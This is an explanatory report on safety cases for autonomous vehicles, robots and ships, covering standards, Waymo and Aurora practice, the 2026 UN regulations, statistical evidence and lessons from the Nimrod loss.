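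UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement followed by prompts. The article quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

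The third edition (UL, 2023) is 291 pages long, but its lists of prompts are not meant to be exhaustive. Its examples extend beyond orderly roads to include a field used for overflow parking, with cows, hay bales and no lane markings. A developer may exclude such places from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk.

A developer that excludes snow from the ODD, for example, still has to consider a taxi caught in an unexpected snowfall. It might argue that the taxi can stop safely enough in its lane despite the snow, and that taxis will be caught this way too rarely in the chosen city to matter much. The second claim depends on the local climate, so the same vehicle with the same ODD could need a new argument in a colder city.

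Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, supply the structure that UL 4600 leaves to the developer. They work at Edge Case Research, an American company that advises makers of autonomous vehicles. The framework's top claim is that the automated driver is "safe enough to operate in the considered operational design domain". Three branches support this claim. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers safety in service.

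The framework attaches indicators to its claims to detect when a claim might be false. Some count crashes and near misses, while others, such as the rate of perception failures, can give an earlier warning. Engineers also estimate how often the causes of each hazard will occur and compare these estimates with fleet records. Suppose they expect heavy rain during 1% of driving hours, but the fleet encounters it during 3%. Accidents caused by heavy rain could then be three times as frequent as expected, even if every vehicle stays inside its ODD.

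Unlike SACE, the framework has no main branch for operation outside the ODD. Wagner and Carlan intend developers to use it with UL 4600, whose rule on exclusions helps to fill this gap. They have published the first nine levels of the argument but not their templates for the underlying engineering documents, and the framework does not yet cover cybersecurity. UL 4600 does not cover whether a human can supervise the vehicle effectively. For example, a developer would have to show that a vehicle gives its promised ten seconds' warning before handing over control, but would need other guidance to show that ten seconds is enough.

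### A delivery robot starts working at night

York's researchers designed their office robot to work in all light levels. Suppose they had first completed a safety case for daylight and then wanted to extend the ODD to package deliveries at night, with the corridor lights off. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* recommends reassessing the capabilities, the ODD and the scenarios whenever one of them changes. Reassessing a claim does not always require new evidence.

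| Claim in the daytime case | At night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency button cuts power to the wheels | Stands | The circuit does not depend on light |
| The map marks stairs and toilets as prohibited | Stands | The layout is the same |
| The robot locates itself correctly on the map | Stands if it uses only lidar | A camera would need new tests |
| The sensors detect stationary obstacles | Needs new evidence | The daytime tests did not include darkness |
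| The robot stops before it hits an obstacle | Needs new evidence | It may detect obstacles later, and cleaners may have wet the floor |
| The scenarios are complete | Needs new evidence | Cleaners, guards with torches and sudden darkness are new |
| A stopped robot can safely wait for help | Needs new evidence | People may not see it, and nobody may come |

Some of the evidence about sensors comes from York's tests, which used three objects that are hard to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. The researchers varied the level, angle and colour temperature of the light, and also tested in complete darkness. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. Without lighting, the robot needed at least its lidar and its point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. A sensor that was optional by day may therefore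 be essential at night, and its failure becomes a new hazard.

In one such combination from the paper, the robot is effectively blind because the light is at 11 lux or below and both the building's lights and the robot's infrared camera have failed. The robot's software therefore has to monitor the light level, the lights and the camera. It can respond to some combinations by entering a reduced domain with a lower speed limit, and a further check has to confirm that the robot has slowed down. The limits for entering and leaving the reduced domain should differ, or passing clouds could make the robot change speed repeatedly as the light moves above and below 11 lux.

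The claim about stopping in time shows why engineers can't examine each change separately. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor. It needs 0.8 metres to stop. On a wet floor, it brakes at half that rate and needs 1.3 metres. If it detects a chair from 2 metres away in daylight and from 1 metre in the dark, it stops in time on a wet floor by day and on a dry floor at night, but hits the chair on a wet floor at night. Reducing its speed to 0.8 metres per second would cut the wet stopping distance to about 0.9 metres, just enough to avoid the collision.

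Some hazards are new because people behave differently at night. A robot that stops in a corridor by day is mainly an obstruction, but in an unlit corridor someone could trip over it, and it could block an escape route with nobody nearby to move it. The daytime safety case may already contain relevant evidence, because UL 4600's rule on exclusions would have required an argument about what happens if a power cut leaves the robot in the dark. But that argument could rely on darkness being rare, which is no longer true for a robot that works every night.

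The owner could avoid much of this work by leaving the corridor lights on. The sensor tests would then remain largely relevant, though the engineers would still have to consider wet floors, unfamiliar scenarios and lighting failures.

Wagner and Carlan want software to identify which parts of a safety case a change affects. Such a tool could follow a recorded link from "darkness" to the camera tests, but it would flag the braking claim only if somebody had also recorded that the cleaners mop the floors at night.

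## How have companies and regulators used these tools?

Waymo and Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, each wrote a safety case before the states where they operated required one. Both have published outlines of their arguments but kept most of the evidence private. California regulators have since begun asking for safety cases, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules that make them central to showing that a vehicle can drive itself safely.

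### Waymo's taxis

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company argues that its taxis are safe. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The argument for this claim deals separately with hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. For example, a blind spot between two sensors would be an architectural hazard, turning too close to a cyclist would be a behavioural one, and a stranded taxi blocking a fire engine would be an operational one.

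Waymo sets acceptance criteria that each new software release has to meet. Some apply to single events and others to aggregate results, such as the predicted collision rate. A release can meet one kind and fail the other. The recall over school buses listed no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in a collision rate alone. A criterion that covered each encounter with a school bus could have exposed it.

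Deciding what counts as "unreasonable" also requires a benchmark. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a demanding one, a model of a driver who is never impaired, tired or distracted. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. But the set contained only crashes between human drivers, so the comparison provides little evidence about mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

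Waymo predicts the risk of each release and then checks the prediction against the fleet's record. It has also widened its ODD gradually. It opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. In California, it expanded from parts of two counties in 2021 to 18 counties in 2026. It carried only its own employees on freeways from January 2024 until it admitted the public in November 2025. Despite this long trial, its taxis drove into closed construction zones five months after admitting the public.

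Waymo's own managers decide whether a release is ready. The 2023 paper explains the method and the kinds of evidence, but outsiders cannot see the complete argument, the thresholds or most of the test results. They can therefore judge whether the method is sensible, but not whether the evidence justifies the top claim.

### Aurora's trucks

Aurora published its *Safety Case Framework* in 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

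- Proficient: the vehicle is safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is safe when part of it fails.
- Continuously improving: the company finds and corrects safety problems.
- Resilient: the vehicle is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

Two of the five concern the company more than the truck, since test results provide little evidence of safety if the staff who produce them are afraid to report faults. The framework also allows for different stages of development. While a trained operator sits behind the wheel, part of the argument can rely on the operator taking over. Once there is no operator, Aurora needs other evidence for the same claims, for instance that a truck can still pull over if its computer fails.

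Aurora also gave investors a percentage, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, for how much of the safety case for its first route was complete. This let investors follow its progress, and in October 2024 the company postponed its launch to April 2025. However, the percentage does not measure how safe the truck is, because the missing part of a case that is 95% complete might be the claim that the truck can detect a person on the hard shoulder at night.

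Aurora's first driverless ODD covered only the freeway route between Dallas and Houston, by day and in good weather. The company finished the safety case in April 2025 and began driving the route without anyone at the wheel. It added night driving that July and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn. A single freeway has few enough ramps, bridges and junctions for engineers to examine each one, which would be impossible for a truck allowed on any road in Texas.

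Weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which had built the trucks but had not written the safety case. PACCAR asked for the observer because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the observer was not necessary for safety.

Texas law at the time did not require Aurora to submit its safety case to anyone. The company has an advisory board of outside safety experts, but it keeps the evidence for its published claims private, as Waymo does. Private advice also gives the public much less basis for judging a safety case than a published independent assessment.

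### The UN rules of June 2026

According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted its rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the European Union, Japan and South Korea apply.

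According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a global technical regulation (GTR) is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it. These countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can use an approval from one of them in the others.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure does not allow this for Regulation 185.

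The final text of Regulation 185 also differs slightly from the drafts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the June 2026 changes mostly fill in numbers and tidy the formatting, but some alter the requirements for data recording and for fallback (what the vehicle does when it cannot continue). Two detailed commentaries discuss the earlier draft of the GTR: Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* and a submission by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers.

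#### What the manufacturer must state

Under the draft that Sidley describes, a manufacturer must specify the ODD's geographic limits, the types, conditions and speed limits of its roads, the weather and light, and the other road users and traffic. These headings are much the same as those in the ISO standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sees little benefit in going beyond that standard, because a loosely defined ODD already requires the manufacturer to do more testing. This is a good reason to expect precise limits on the conditions that a manufacturer has thought of, but it doesn't protect against the omission of a condition, such as the depth of water on a road.

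The rules apply to Level 3 systems and above. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some very light vehicles (UNECE, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). The safety case must describe the system, explain how it is kept safe, and present claims, arguments and evidence that it is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The vehicle must also drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to retirement.

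The draft contains some absolute requirements, such as that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits. According to UNECE, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver", and would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard is no easier to measure, but it allows for collisions that no driver could avoid. The Alliance makes a stronger point when it asks how many "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios are enough. Without an answer, a careless manufacturer could stop testing early and claim to have followed the rule just as well as a cautious one that tested indefinitely.

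#### Who assesses the case

Under Regulation 185, a type approval authority, the government body that approves new models, reviews the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The GTR leaves each country to designate an assessor. The draft GTR provides for several checks:

1. An independent reviewer examines the safety case for the manufacturer.
2. The authority or assessor audits the safety management system.
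3. It examines whether the simulations and other test environments are credible.
4. It assesses the safety case itself.
5. If the country wishes, it runs its own tests to confirm the results.

The draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow reviewers from a separate department of the same company, partly to protect trade secrets. It also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. Its members would benefit from lighter checks, but the concern about capacity is reasonable, because countries recognise one another's approvals and a superficial assessment in one country could allow an unsafe vehicle onto roads in many others.

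Assessors also face gaps in Regulation 185. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements with no matching provision for assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Another British paper considers whether an authority could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would suit a company like Aurora, which supplies the driving system for trucks that others build. It would avoid repeating the same audit for every model, but it could leave gaps in legal responsibility, and a supplier might withhold information that the truck maker needs.

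#### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to revise its list of hazards. The vehicles carry a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If several cars misread the same kind of roadworks, for example, the manufacturer would add the hazard to its list, correct the software and update the affected claims in its safety case.

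In the draft GTR, medical attention or the towing of a vehicle triggers some reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as medical attention, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. These thresholds would produce many trivial reports and still miss events such as the school-bus violations, in which nobody was hurt and no car needed towing.

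Near misses could give an earlier warning. According to a European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested two measures on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for comparing groups of journeys, but an alarm based on the measure would often be wrong, because almost all driving is normal and false alarms on even a small share of it would outnumber the crashes.

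#### Guidance and unfinished questions

Experts are also drafting a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities interpret both texts. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Some of the suggested changes concern the ODD. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) from WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposes that the guidance recognise dependencies between the values of attributes, such as a lower speed limit in heavy rain, as well as between the attributes themselves. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that a vehicle leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place, whether or not someone on board can take over. The papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs leave open when the system may be used again after such a stop.

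Japan has raised a harder problem with some newer vehicles, which use one AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. A safety case usually divides the task into parts, such as detecting a person and deciding to brake, but a single model may have no such parts to examine. Its failures are also difficult to reproduce and explain, so incident reports are less useful for correcting the hazard analysis. So far, Japan has proposed a process for discussing these systems but no specific requirements.

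The group responsible for revising the rules is due to discuss the safety case provisions at a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A request for the group's mandate includes plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

### British and American law

National law determines whether a company must show its safety case to anyone. In early December 2026 the position was as follows.

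| Rules | Is a safety case compulsory? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, once in force | An approval authority, before sale |
| United Kingdom | Not yet settled in detailed rules | The government will authorise vehicles |
| United States, federal | No | No one routinely |
| California | Yes, under rules adopted in April 2026 | The Department of Motor Vehicles |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In July 2026, Gardner expected the UN rules to shape the technical requirements, but much of the secondary legislation on approval, authorisation and licensing was still to come. The government plans to complete the system in the second half of 2027. It already asks companies to prepare a safety case for trials, through a code of practice that is not itself law.

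In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes mainly when a defect appears, as in Waymo's recalls. No federal standard yet covers automated driving. The law requires these standards to be objective, which makes it awkward to write one that requires a convincing safety argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests requiring safety cases through a separate regulation on documentation. NHTSA could then audit the safety cases without approving each vehicle first.

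This would keep American companies free to deploy quickly, but regulators might not see a weak safety argument until after an accident. Requiring approval in advance instead would delay safe vehicles as well as unsafe ones.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on the draft GTR to inform the American position. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and a chapter on safety cases is among the possible topics. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would give NHTSA clearer powers over automated vehicles and is intended to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

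The federal government has also been loosening its vehicle rules. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA asked in January which standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. But it has also sought to renew its incident reporting requirements, in streamlined form, for another three years.

California has gone further than the federal government. It requires a safety case before it grants a permit, and it can restrict a company afterwards, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Its approach is therefore closer to Regulation 185 than to federal law, except that its approval doesn't apply in other states.

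China was also preparing national rules while the UN drafts were under discussion. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records the Chinese representative's statement that the national rules drew on the GTR and added more detailed provisions.

### From roads to the sea

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025), written by staff at a British safety consultancy, proposes adapting the method from roads to naval and commercial vessels that use AI to avoid collisions. The paper applies the proposal to an illustrative example, which is evidence that engineers can adapt the method, but not that the result is safe.

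British naval vessels already need a safety case under the Ministry of Defence's standard, and Barker and colleagues keep it almost unchanged as the overall argument. They concentrate on the evidence for the ship's AI, which existing maritime practice does not adequately cover. Older methods assume either that a system behaves the same way each time or that a crew can intervene.

The hazard analysis also carried over. It follows IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. Engineers identify what could go wrong, assess the risk and give each safety function a target called a safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Higher levels require more evidence. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

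Trouble-free sailing alone could hardly show that a ship has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To be 95% confident of that rate, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 340 years for one ship. A company with thousands of taxis can collect hours much faster than the owner of a few vessels. Safety claims about ships therefore have to rely more on evidence about how engineers built and tested the software.

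For that evidence, Barker and colleagues use a technical report on AI that the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2024. The report classifies AI by how much control it has and by how well engineers can assure it. For example, a system that combines radar and camera data to avoid other ships belongs to the level with the most control if its software can decide on a change of course. If the software only informs an officer who decides, the system belongs to the level below.

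The second classification depends on the technology. Engineers can fully specify a program that applies fixed rules about which ship gives way, so the older standard is enough. A neural network that recognises boats in camera images needs additional methods. The report adds a third class for AI that no known set of methods can adequately assure. One collision-avoidance system can contain parts from different classes, and the safety case has to treat them differently.

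Barker and colleagues divide the argument for the AI into three stages: gathering data, learning from it and producing an output. At each stage, engineers state which properties they need, how they will achieve and check them, and what result is good enough. For the camera network, they might require images of small boats in low sun, then test whether the trained network finds such boats, then check that the ship turns early enough. This approach closely resembles York's AMLAS method, which Barker and colleagues consider useful but not yet suited to the highest safety integrity levels.

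The ODD fit ships less well. Developers have mostly tested autonomous ships within limited "operational envelopes", which serve the same purpose. But a ship may switch between autonomous, supervised and remote control during one voyage, so its permitted conditions depend on the control mode. For example, an owner might allow autonomy in open water but require a remote operator near a harbour. Barker and colleagues recommend widening the envelope gradually, as Waymo and Aurora have done on land.

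Another difficulty is that they adopt an international definition under which an autonomous system can modify its own "intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. An ODD is meant to prevent this, since a ship that extended its own domain could sail into conditions for which nobody had any evidence. A safety case for such a ship would need either to let only people change the domain or to show that the ship changes it only within limits that engineers have already tested.

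A ship also can't always rely on stopping as a taxi can, because it drifts with the wind and current once its engines stop. Drifting may be acceptable for hours in open water, but near rocks or in a busy channel the ship may have to keep steering. Engineers would have to define a different minimal risk condition for each part of the voyage and show that the ship can reach it after the failures they expect.

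Autonomous ships also had no common set of binding rules in mid-2025, and most had until then relied on arguments made case by case. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, was still developing its code for them, and Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory version by 2032.

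## How much evidence does a safety case need, and does the method make systems safer?

A company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and probably billions, to show from road data alone that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Companies therefore combine road data with simulations, track tests and records of how they built the software, and they have to explain in the safety case why the combination is enough. Waymo's taxis now have a strong crash record on city streets, but there is much less evidence that writing safety cases makes systems safer.

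### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, engineers can ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

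p ≈ 3/n

If a system succeeds in 300 trials in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. This figure is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The trials can be miles, hours or braking tests, as long as they are independent and alike.

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years to cover, driving day and night at 25 mph. That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Each death would increase the distance needed to support the same claim.

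| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

A company would probably want to show that its cars are better than human drivers by a definite amount. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20% safer, the company would need to drive them 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating any improvement. For an 80% chance, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

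Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles as the benchmark, the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to 161 million. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions at junctions and still fail in a rare situation at high speed.

### New software and new roads

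By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Yet Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. The minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths and a constant failure rate, but Waymo's miles come from many software releases. The company pools these miles because each release has too little data on its own.

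A rough calculation shows that a month of driving is too little to establish a release's death rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, which implies that the fleet drove at least 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a release is in service for a month and nobody dies, the upper bound for that release alone is 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the national rate. A month is long enough, however, to detect a large rise in injury crashes. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 57 at the rate Waymo uses for comparison, and Waymo's taxis would have about 10 at their usual rate.

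Engineers can count miles driven by an older release only if they can argue that the new release behaves like the old one. They might replay recorded journeys and find that both releases make the same decision in 99.9% of situations. The remaining 0.1% could easily contain every crash that the new release will cause, because crashes are rare even for human drivers, who have only about two reported crashes per million miles.

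Widening the ODD creates a similar problem. A taxi fleet that has driven 275 million miles, all on city streets, has no record on freeways. After its first 10 million freeway miles without a death, the upper bound on its freeway death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Engineers can reduce the testing needed by dividing a failure into parts and measuring each part where that is easiest. Suppose road data show that a child runs in front of a car about once every 100,000 miles. If the car stops in time in all 300 of 300 independent track tests, its failure rate in this situation is probably below 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such failure every 10 million miles. To establish the same figure by driving alone, they would need 30 million miles without such a failure.

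The calculation depends on the staged children resembling real ones, and it covers only the situations that someone thought to stage. Road data also include unexpected situations, but the worst of these rarely appear.

Simulation can produce many rare events. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which other road users behave naturally instead of following scripts. In about 6,000 test runs, its developers estimated that the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. But they gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by poor perception.

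A bad simulation result is more informative than a good one. If a car crashes every 240 miles in a reasonably realistic simulator, its makers have a strong reason to keep it off the road, but if it never crashes, they still have to show that the simulator includes the conditions in which a real car would crash.

Process evidence covers how people built the system, such as hazard reviews, checks on training data and the qualifications of staff. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which they consider safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because aircraft don't crash in tests. Process evidence can make a limited number of road miles more persuasive. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. The table shows how 50 million miles without a death should change an engineer's confidence that the car is good.

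| Confidence before driving | Confidence after 50 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same driving record can leave an engineer about 50% confident or nearly certain, depending on what the engineer believed beforehand. Process evidence is valuable because it informs that earlier belief, but it can also mislead. Careful procedures can produce a bad car, and nobody has a reliable way to convert the minutes of hazard review meetings into a starting confidence of, say, 90%. A company that overrates its own procedures will be convinced by too little driving.

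Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods companies used. They recommended pilot studies and regulation designed to change as evidence came in. The amount of evidence a company needs therefore depends on how many people the next step would expose to a mistake and how quickly the company could reverse that step. A trial with 20 taxis can reasonably start with weaker evidence than a service in 18 counties.

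### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and divided the crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

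Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for surface streets in the counties where it operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and raises the benchmark for injury crashes because it assumes people fail to report 32% of them.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
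|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The figures include crashes that another driver caused. They exclude freeways, so they provide no evidence against California's decision to bar Waymo from freeways.

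The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently compared Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. During the period it studied, companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them.

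Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that clearly or possibly passed the test. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

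The size of the measured improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the streets where its taxis drive, while the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area. The two benchmarks also cover different years. Waymo's taxis do better than human drivers on either benchmark, and on the IIHS figures their injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower.

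Empty taxis could also explain part of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved a taxi with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder because nobody records how many miles they drive.

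Waymo's safety advantage is smallest in crashes where the other driver has the most control. Its taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

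All these studies measure how the vehicles perform, but they do not isolate the effect of the safety case. Waymo also has expensive sensors, a large engineering staff and years of driving data, and nobody has observed the same company without a safety case. Comparing Waymo with other companies would also be difficult, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it can compare only the mix of crash types.

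The studies cannot isolate the effect of the ODD either. The researchers exclude freeways and match locations to remove some of the advantage of driving only in chosen places, but they cannot match the weather in the same way. If Waymo suspends its service during a storm while people keep driving, avoiding those miles lowers its crash rate.

### The Nimrod's safety case

When a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, the aircraft had a safety case that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed the year before. A safety case should expose hazards such as a hot pipe close to places where fuel could collect.

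In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would probably have prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the Ministry. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that these failures reflected a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and the safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption.

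The aircraft's long record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling, a capability that engineers had added in the 1980s. Flights without refuelling provided little evidence about that hazard, just as miles driven in a city provide little evidence about safety on freeways.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method, but in a shorter form he proposed to call a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry later considered and rejected risk cases. The review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly and give false reassurance. But one disaster cannot show how often this happens, because when a safety case prevents an accident, there is no accident to investigate.

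### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks part of the problem is trying to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who do this tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

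An engineer who has to show that a driverless taxi recognises traffic cones may collect thousands of images in which it does. If the same engineer is instead asked how the taxi could enter a closed lane, they are more likely to notice that it could recognise every cone and still drive between them.

Defeaters are the most direct reply to Leveson, since they require engineers to record reasons why a claim might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt and suggest building a counter-case that aims to refute the claim, but their templates don't cover methods for reducing bias. An engineer who expects a system to be safe can still write only defeaters that are easy to answer and miss a serious one.

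Under the stricter rule in Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. This rule would have caught part of the Nimrod failure. With so many hazards open or unclassified, the claim that the aircraft was acceptably safe would have been unsupported. But the rule works only if someone has the authority to enforce it, and the Nimrod's managers had enough information to ask about the open hazards without any new notation.

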